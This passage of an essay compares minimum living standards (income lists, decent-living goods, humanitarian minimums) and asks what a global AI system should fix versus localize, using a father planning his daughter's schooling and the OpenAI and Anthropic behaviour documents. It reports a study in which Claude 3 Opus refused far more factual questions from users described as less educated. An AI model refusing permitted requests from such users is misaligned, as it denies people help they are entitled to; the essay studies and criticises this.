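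The change also depends on the size of the area the list covers. The expected wait for a social home with three or more bedrooms is about eight months in Tonbridge and Malling and over 75 years in Mansfield. A lone parent in Tonbridge may need to rent privately for only a few months, but the national list includes private rent in her costs permanently. A government that looked only at the new totals might conclude it should raise benefits, when building social housing would bring the requirement back down.

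The number of people below a minimum depends on how much the minimum includes. The Rural Services Network's *UK Poverty* (2026) reports that about one in five people in the UK were in poverty in 2023/24. The official poverty line is 60 per cent of median income, and almost everyone below it is also below the Minimum Income Standard, as are many people above it. Wade's *4.2 million working households don't earn enough for a decent life* (2026) reports that around 25 million people, over a third of the population, are below the Standard, up from 16.5 million in 2008/09. Because groups keep revising the list of what the Standard includes, part of that increase may come from what they have added.

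### One material list for the whole world

Rao and Min (2017), in *Decent Living Standards*, criticise the British method because what people call needs can reflect the comforts they are used to. They wanted a list that would hold everywhere, partly so that researchers could calculate the resources needed to end poverty. An item belongs on the list only if it serves a basic need or capability and doesn't damage anyone else's. It must also be either the only thing that serves that purpose or the one an overwhelming majority prefers, in every country where people can get it and afford it.

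Their list is much more specific than Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs. It includes:

- at least 30 square metres of floor space for up to three people, and 10 more for each extra person;
- 50 litres of water per person per day, an indoor toilet and electric light;
- a small refrigerator, a clean stove and shared washing machines;
- a phone, and a television or computer;
- nine years of schooling;
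- national health spending of roughly $450 to $700 per person a year, adjusted for local prices.

Some things are left for local people to decide. Both meat and vegetarian diets can nourish people, and neither is popular everywhere, so the food requirement is defined in terms of nutrients. Clothing only has to suit the climate and daily activity. Cars count as a requirement only in remote places, because public transport can replace them elsewhere.

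Rao and Min base their health spending figure on evidence about where extra money stops lengthening lives. Their figure of nine years of schooling is the low end of what most governments with a legal minimum require, so it reflects government policy rather than evidence about what happens to children who leave earlier.

The refrigerator is the hardest item to defend. Rao and Min admit that city-dwellers who can buy fresh food every day may not need one. They include it because almost every household in rich countries has one, as do over 90 per cent of urban households above a certain income in China, India, Brazil and South Africa. That is evidence of what people want when they can afford it, but also of a comfort they are used to, which was Rao and Min's complaint about the British list. A refrigerator is a need where food spoils quickly and the market is far away, but its popularity alone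 shows only that many people want one.

Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) measured these goods directly in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world* and found that more people lack decent living standards than have incomes below even a medium poverty line. The trade magazine pv Europe reports that over 60 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa lack at least half of the items the study measured. The share lacking at least one item would be higher, so researchers who agree on the list can still disagree about how many people are deprived.

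Kikstra and colleagues also estimated that decent living for everyone would take 156 exajoules of energy a year after 2040. The world now uses over 400, they write in Carbon Brief's *Energy needed to eradicate poverty ‘compatible with climate goals’* (2021). The energy needed per person ranges from about 9 gigajoules a year in some hot countries to 36 in some cold, rich ones, where people need more heating and often travel by car.

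Suppose an international agreement guaranteed everyone in a world of nine billion people the same amount of energy instead of the same living standards. At 9 gigajoules each, the total would be 81 exajoules, and people in cold countries would go without heating. At 36 gigajoules each, it would be 324 exajoules, about twice the estimate, and people in hot countries would get up to four times what they need. Guaranteeing living standards and letting energy use vary would take less energy than the 36-gigajoule guarantee and protect people better than the 9-gigajoule one. But some of the variation in energy needs comes from how countries have built their cities, so an agreement that accepted car travel as a reason for needing more energy would reward countries for neglecting public transport.

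### Litres, calories and the size of a child's arm

Humanitarian agencies need standards they can apply within days, often to people whose language they don't speak. The historian Joël Glasman's *Humanitarianism and the Quantification of Human Needs* (2020) explains how they came to rely on numbers. The Geneva Convention of 1864 required armies to care for wounded soldiers of any nation but set no amounts. Henri Dunant, whose work inspired the convention, described groans, gangrene, bandages and chicken broth without giving quantities.

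Economists and doctors then began to calculate how much food workers and soldiers required. After the Second World War Jean Pictet, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, turned this way of thinking into a principle. He reasoned that aid is too scarce to relieve all suffering, so agencies should give it in proportion to need and help the most urgent cases first. To do that, they have to compare people's needs. Glasman adds that the principle helped the Committee against its rivals, the national Red Cross societies, because they mostly helped their own citizens.

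At first, these measurements did not apply to everyone equally. Colonial governments assigned Europeans and "native" populations different needs, and African politicians and trade unionists had to fight the distinction. International organisations did not make basic needs a worldwide measure until the 1970s. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when officials adapt a standard to local conditions, because they may be using those conditions as an excuse to give people less.

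In the late 1990s a group of aid agencies published common minimum standards in the Sphere Handbook. The 2018 edition includes 15 litres of water per person per day and 3.5 square metres of covered living space per person, and agencies usually plan rations around 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. Health workers also measure children's upper arms with a tape, and they classify a child between six months and five years old as having severe acute malnutrition if the arm measures less than 115 millimetres around. In 2009 the World Health Organization and UNICEF raised this limit from 110 millimetres because children just above the old limit were also at high risk of dying. The change reclassified a child whose arm measured 112 millimetres as severely malnourished.

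A mother who has only ever seen thin children may tell a discussion group that her daughter is healthy, but her low expectations don't alter a tape measurement. The tape also works whatever the family eats. It can't measure autonomy or respect, though, and an agency that counted only calories could approve a ration that gave people scurvy. Experts choose the measures, and Glasman argues that talk of a worldwide consensus on them hides how much more money and power the global North has.

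| | Minimum Income Standard | Decent Living Standards | Emergency standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | A general definition of an acceptable life, and one priced list for each type of household | A list of goods and services for the whole world | Bodily measurements and minimum quantities |
| Who fixed it | Public groups, with advice on nutrition and heating | Researchers, using scientific evidence, national laws and ownership figures | Aid agencies and UN bodies |
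| What can vary | The list, as new groups revise it | Diet, clothing, transport and energy | The food and equipment that meet the minimum |
| What happens when the level moves | Pricing private instead of social renting adds £7,800 to a lone parent's required earnings | Giving everyone the highest national energy requirement roughly doubles the total | Raising the arm limit by 5 millimetres counts more children as severely malnourished |

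A family can count as deprived under one standard but not another. Suppose four people share 20 square metres and get 100 litres of water a day. The emergency minimums for four people are 14 square metres and 60 litres, so an aid agency would say the family has enough of both. Rao and Min would require 40 square metres and 200 litres, so they would say it has half of what it needs.

The two standards cover different periods. People can survive a few months on quantities that would harm or exhaust them over a lifetime, so each may be right for its purpose. But many refugees stay in camps for years, and an agency that is using the emergency minimums in the tenth year will still record that the family has enough.

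## What a global AI system fixes for everyone and what it adapts

An aid agency can change its standard when the situation changes. A company that offers a single AI system around the world has less freedom to do this, because the same trained model serves a student in Tallinn and a farmer in rural Niger. The company can still adapt the model's behavior to one user through personalization, for example by storing the fact that she is vegetarian, or to a country or culture through localization. The system's fixed floor is whatever neither personalization nor localization is allowed to change.

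Designers have to choose a level of abstraction when they write down a floor. They put whatever they describe as a need into the floor and leave whatever they describe as a satisfier to personalization or localization. They can't avoid the choice by leaving everything open, because that would set the floor at nothing, and the model's answers would still follow patterns in its training text, much of which is in English.

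### One daughter and three floors

Suppose a father in a rural district asks an AI system to help him plan the next ten years for his twelve-year-old daughter, who does well in class. Most girls there leave school at about thirteen, and many marry soon afterwards. The nearest secondary school is 30 kilometres away. The system can only choose what to suggest, what to ask and what to refuse, because it can't build a school or speak to the girl. Its floor is therefore what it will do in every such conversation.

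If the floor is "well-being", the system has to look for a plan that is good for her. The father may think she would be best off marrying young into a kind and prosperous family, and many of his neighbours would agree. A teacher in the district may think she would be best off boarding near the secondary school. The floor permits both plans, and the system will probably follow whichever the father already prefers.

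If the floor is "being able to understand and choose", the daughter must end up able to understand the information that affects her and make her own decisions about work, marriage and where to live. How she gets there can vary. She could stay with an aunt near the school, study by radio, or learn tailoring by day and take reading classes in the evening. But the system couldn't endorse a plan in which she stops learning at thirteen and her parents choose her husband at fifteen. It would also have a reason to ask what she wants, which her father may not have mentioned.

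If the floor is "completed secondary schooling", the system has to treat the tailoring plan as a failure even if she would learn to read, keep accounts and support herself. The system would also have little to offer a family with no safe way to get her to school. Yet this floor protects her less than it seems to, because a girl can finish school and still have no say in whom she marries.

| Floor | Leave school at 13, marry at 15 | Learn a trade, with evening classes | Finish school, then marry a man she can't refuse |
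|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |
| Being able to understand and choose | Excludes it | Permits it | Excludes it |
| Completed secondary schooling | Excludes it | Excludes it | Permits it |

Designers can describe the floor too abstractly or too specifically. "Well-being" is too abstract because it excludes none of the plans in the table. Designers can look for this error by checking whether the floor excludes any of the plans that people in the district actually propose. A floor of "completed secondary schooling" is too specific, since it imposes one culture's satisfier on others. To look for this error, designers can ask whether anyone manages without the item and comes to no serious harm.

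The middle floor also has a weakness, because "understand and choose" can mean a lot or a little. A girl who knows how to run a household and may pick between two suitors arguably does both. Doyal and Gough's two standards of autonomy are vague in the same way. Designers could be more precise by listing checkable outcomes, such as whether she will be able to follow a clinic's instructions, find out what the law says about marriage, and refuse a marriage without losing her home.

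This girl may still need secondary schooling, because whether something is a need depends on the population and time-span being considered. If she is going to look for work in a city where every employer asks for a certificate, she may have no substitute for one. The system should then tell her father so, as a fact about that city.

The level of a floor is also separate from its force, which is what the system does when a plan falls below it. The system could refuse to help, give a warning, ask a question or just mention a relevant fact. "Completed secondary schooling" would be a bad condition for getting help, but it is worth mentioning. World Bank researchers estimated in 2018 that women with secondary education earn almost twice as much as women with no education. Some of that gap probably reflects family background, but a father planning ten years ahead would want to know about it.

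How forcefully the system responds matters because it can't tell one father from another. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and describes a model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 fathers hope to keep their daughters in school, 350 are undecided and 50 have already promised the girl to someone. Refusing all of them would deny help to 950 families and only inconvenience the other 50, who can arrange a wedding without the system. A reply that describes ways to go on learning, gives the legal age of marriage and asks what the girl wants would take the 600 a minute to read and might influence the 350. The system could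 refuse only when a father asks for help with the wedding of a child.

### Needs-aware AI

In *Needs and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins argued that people have always used technology to meet their needs, and they called for "needs-aware" AI systems. Watkins had earlier worked in needs assessment, where he defined a need as a gap between the results people have and the results they ought to have. By that definition, a training course is one possible way to close a gap rather than a need in itself.

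This would stop a designer from listing "a tutor" as the need when the problem is that children can't read. But it doesn't determine the right level of abstraction, because "has no certificate", "can't read a contract" and "has no say in her future" all describe gaps in the daughter's results.

The large AI companies took a different approach. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after training it partly on people's ratings of its answers. Ratings reflect what the raters prefer, so they are closer to evidence of wants than of needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents about how their models should behave. These documents cover conduct and rights but do not apply a theory of needs. They mostly use the word "need" in the instrumental sense, as when Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider the "underlying need" behind a request. Still, each document fixes some things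 and lets others vary, so it has to describe the fixed things at some level of abstraction.

### OpenAI's facts and tone

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. They are about as abstract as "well-being". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that few people would disagree with these values and that they often conflict.

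More specific rules therefore largely determine what stays fixed and what adapts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the structure as of March, separates hard rules from defaults. Users and the developers who build products on the model can override the defaults but not the hard rules, which mostly forbid things that could cause catastrophes or direct physical harm. Among the defaults, tone can shift with the context alone, while truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. Most rules are still defaults in the October version, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

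The Model Spec also contains "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) commits to preventing any use of its models for atrocities, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or undermining human autonomy. It also promises to safeguard privacy.

Further principles cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Under these principles, people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and personalization and localization may override only the weakest level of default, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages other companies that use its models to follow these principles but doesn't require it. The father might therefore get less protection from a local company's app than from ChatGPT, even if both run on the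 same model.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) applies the principles to whole countries. It says that localization may affect language or tone but can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI is testing the approach in Estonia with a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

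The Estonian pilot adapts to the curriculum as well as to language and tone. A curriculum determines which events history pupils study, so it affects the balance of facts they learn even if every fact is true. OpenAI could say that the curriculum only sets the topic, and that a pupil who asks about something else will get the same answer as anyone else. If the rule means that, it is workable, and an outsider could test it by asking the Estonian and ordinary versions the same questions.

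Under the rule, ChatGPT can reply to the father in Hausa and speak respectfully of local customs, but it must give him the same evidence about girls' schooling that it would give a father in Oslo. The rule does protect the facts he receives, but it doesn't protect his daughter, because ChatGPT could report all the evidence accurately and then help him plan her wedding.

The exception for legal compliance could also make the floor lowest where girls have the fewest alternatives. Afghanistan's rulers have kept girls out of secondary school since 2021. If a government like theirs also made it illegal to describe other ways for girls to study, OpenAI could leave those options out, though it would have to tell the father that something was missing.

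The October version comes closer to the middle floor in the table. Newsroom America describes the value of human agency as strengthening "people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". But in this conversation the model most obviously supports the father's agency. His daughter comes under the value of care, which covers everyone a decision affects. That value also includes following relevant social norms, which in her district favour early marriage.

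According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new text, a model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and should not privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model following this guidance could tell the father what his daughter could lose without pretending to know what he really wants.

The new version also restricts personalization. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that the model should not use what it remembers about someone merely because it is available, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. That would be a good test of localization too. The father shouldn't have to wonder whether he would have heard about more options if he hadn't said where he lives. The Model Spec is a statement of intent,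 and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow it.

### Anthropic's layers and entitlements

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Like the Model Spec, it has layers. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, and operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can customise the model within those bounds. Users can adjust it further if the operator allows. For example, an operator that runs a debating app can turn off the default of giving a balanced view, and a user can ask for harsher feedback on her writing.

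Nobody can lift Claude's seven "hard constraints". They forbid it, for example, to help make weapons capable of mass casualties, attack power grids or water systems, or produce sexual material involving children. These prohibitions are quite specific and aimed at extreme cases, so they don't affect most family decisions.

Askell and colleagues reserve some other protections for users, and operators can't remove them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default:

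- tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere;
- refer them to relevant emergency services, or give basic safety information, when someone's life is at risk;
- never deceive or manipulate them against their interests, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks;
- treat them with basic dignity.

The guarantee about emergencies is at a useful level of abstraction. It is specific enough for a tester to catch a model that breaks it, but the word "relevant" allows the service to vary by place. A village with no ambulance, for example, may have a health worker with a motorbike.

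The constitution also contains an example of the second error. Askell and colleagues imagine training Claude to "always recommend professional help" when people discuss emotional topics, even when this isn't in their interest. They worry that the model would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. A therapist is one satisfier of the need for emotional support, and in many places people talk to a grandmother or an imam instead. The constitution makes suggesting professional help a default that users can turn off if there are no signs of risk.

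Anthropic leaves more to judgment than OpenAI does. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about what that involves. For example, they say people generally recognise flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive. They prefer judgment because rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when someone follows them rigidly, but they accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The answer the father gets could therefore fit his family better than any rule would, but nobody can predict it from the constitution.

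The listed entitlements belong to users, so the father has them and the daughter doesn't. Claude should still consider the well-being of people outside the conversation, and it has to weigh values such as equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. It should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own "purview". Much of the disagreement in the daughter's district is about whether a daughter's schooling is within her father's purview, and the constitution doesn't settle that.

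### Whether advice carries one culture's assumptions

A model has to recommend something even where the documents leave the choice open, so its defaults matter. *CCD-Bench* (2025) tests models on 2,182 dilemmas in which cultural values conflict. For each dilemma, 17 models chose among ten unlabelled answers, each written to fit a different group of countries. Random choice would select each group's answer 10 per cent of the time. The models chose the answer for Nordic Europe 20.2 per cent of the time and the one for Germanic Europe 12.4 per cent, while the answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa got less than 6 per cent each.

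The models favour some cultures, though they chose a Nordic answer only one time in five. All the prompts were in English, which may have pushed the results towards the values of English-speaking countries. All ten answers were meant to be legitimate, so the test measures which satisfiers the models prefer and doesn't show that they violate anyone's needs.

The models' explanations are more surprising. They repeatedly cited planning for the future and performance, and fewer than 3 per cent relied on equality between men and women. This may be partly because few of the dilemmas were about gender. But it suggests that a model could make both errors in one reply, by exporting a Northern European style of advice and still not pointing out that a plan is unfair to a girl.

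A model's answers on a multiple-choice test may also differ from the ones people get when they ask it for help. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) similarly objects that models may answer a questionnaire more carefully when a question is obviously about cultural values. It instead tests three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on personal dilemmas such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and questioning authority, and covers ten countries on five continents. Two other language models judge how individualist the advice is, and the baseline comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs.

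This is a better way to find out what users receive, but survey answers are a doubtful basis for setting a floor. The World Values Survey includes the statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. In a country where most people agree, a model could match public opinion perfectly by treating university as less important for daughters. If the model's advice differs from the local average, it may be exporting a foreign satisfier or protecting something everyone needs, and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

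### Whether adaptation brings stereotypes or weaker protection

Developers can adapt a model by telling it where the user comes from. In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Yan Tao and colleagues put survey questions to five OpenAI models. Without such instructions, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models to answer like someone from a particular country, the later models moved closer to the real survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories, but the instruction didn't help for the rest.

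Different methods of adaptation can also lead to different advice. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) translates English questions about workplaces, relationships and family disagreements into twelve languages. It compares the advice eight models give when they play a "native speaker" with the advice they give when they process or write in the language. As the title indicates, the two are not equivalent. A company that localizes with an instruction such as "answer as a Hausa speaker would" can't assume it will get what the model would write in Hausa. OpenAI's rule wouldn't necessarily catch the difference, since two replies can contain the same facts and recommend different things.

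A model asked to answer as a member of a group can produce stereotypes. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson had four models answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups and ran a series of studies with 3,200 people. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders thought a group's members would say than to what the members said. They also varied less than real people's answers do. The groups were defined by categories such as race and gender, not nationality, so this is only indirect evidence about countries. But a model that makes the same mistake about the father's district would assume that he wants his daughter married, when he may be writing because he doesn't want her to marry.

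The clearest sign of weaker protection comes from older models. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara put short invented biographies in front of factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. Accuracy also tended to be lower for such users across the three models tested, though nobody had asked the models to treat them differently. Newer models may do better, and the study tested factual questions rather than family advice, but users with less English and less schooling are also likely to have fewer other places to ask.

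None of these studies separates what should stay fixed from what may vary. To do that, researchers could send the father's question to a model as if from twenty countries, in the local languages, with and without details about religion and income. They would count how often the replies include a way for the girl to keep learning, the legal age of marriage, and a question about what she wants. Those counts should hardly change from country to country, but the kind of school or training the model suggests should change a good deal. If it didn't, the model would be ignoring local conditions.

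### Thin floors and thicker ones

A minimal set of universal standards might include only a ban on severe harm and a duty not to deceive. A larger set would add things like "being able to understand and choose".

OpenAI gives the main argument for keeping the floor thin. In its March essay, it writes that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is reasonable for any company, given the doubts about who may legitimately set the level. Mistakes in a floor also spread further than mistakes in a local policy. If a ministry wrongly insists on secondary schooling, it harms one country, but a model repeats the mistake to everybody. And if a father feels that a machine is lecturing him, he can close the app, which does nothing for his daughter.

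But fixing only a few rules for everyone doesn't keep a company out of moral questions, because the model's defaults shape its answers wherever no rule applies. If those defaults lean towards Northern Europe, as *CCD-Bench* suggests, then having fewer written rules gives more influence to a bias that nobody chose. OpenAI also argues, in the same essay, that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the boundaries should lie. That is a good argument against the first error, and it applies to family advice as well as to dangerous content.

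People who want a thicker floor can add that the user is not always the person whose need is at stake. OpenAI's case for a thin floor relies heavily on users' freedom to run their own lives, but the daughter isn't using the system. Even if she were, her expectations might be low. A model that adjusts its advice to local expectations could also offer people less, as colonial officials did, even if nobody intended it. The stakes are higher where people have nobody else to ask, which is also where access to AI comes closest to being a need.

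A defender of thin floors could reply that the system has too little information to insist on anything, such as whether the road to the school is safe or whether the aunt is kind. This objection is strong against a specific floor but weaker against the middle floor, which fixes a result and leaves the family to work out how to reach it. The defender could also say that a model with many things to mention will nag. Askell and colleagues list lecturing, moralising and unnecessary warnings among the ways Claude can fail people. The model could avoid most of that by raising a point once, when it bears on the decision, and then continuing with the plan.

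Much of the disagreement comes from treating every item in the floor as a ground for refusal. It makes sense to have few grounds for refusal, but there can be more items that the model only has to mention or ask about, because a father who disagrees can say so and carry on. Both companies already do something like this when they promise people access to safety information. The best design is probably a short list of refusals and a longer list of information and questions, with the longer list written at about the level of "being able to understand and choose".

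Some cases would still be hard. The father may read everything, talk to his daughter and decide that she will marry at sixteen, in a country where the law allows it. The system could decline to help with the wedding but keep helping with her reading, her health and some savings in her own name. Whether it should decline depends on how much harm such a marriage does and how free she was to refuse it, and the system has only her father's account of both.
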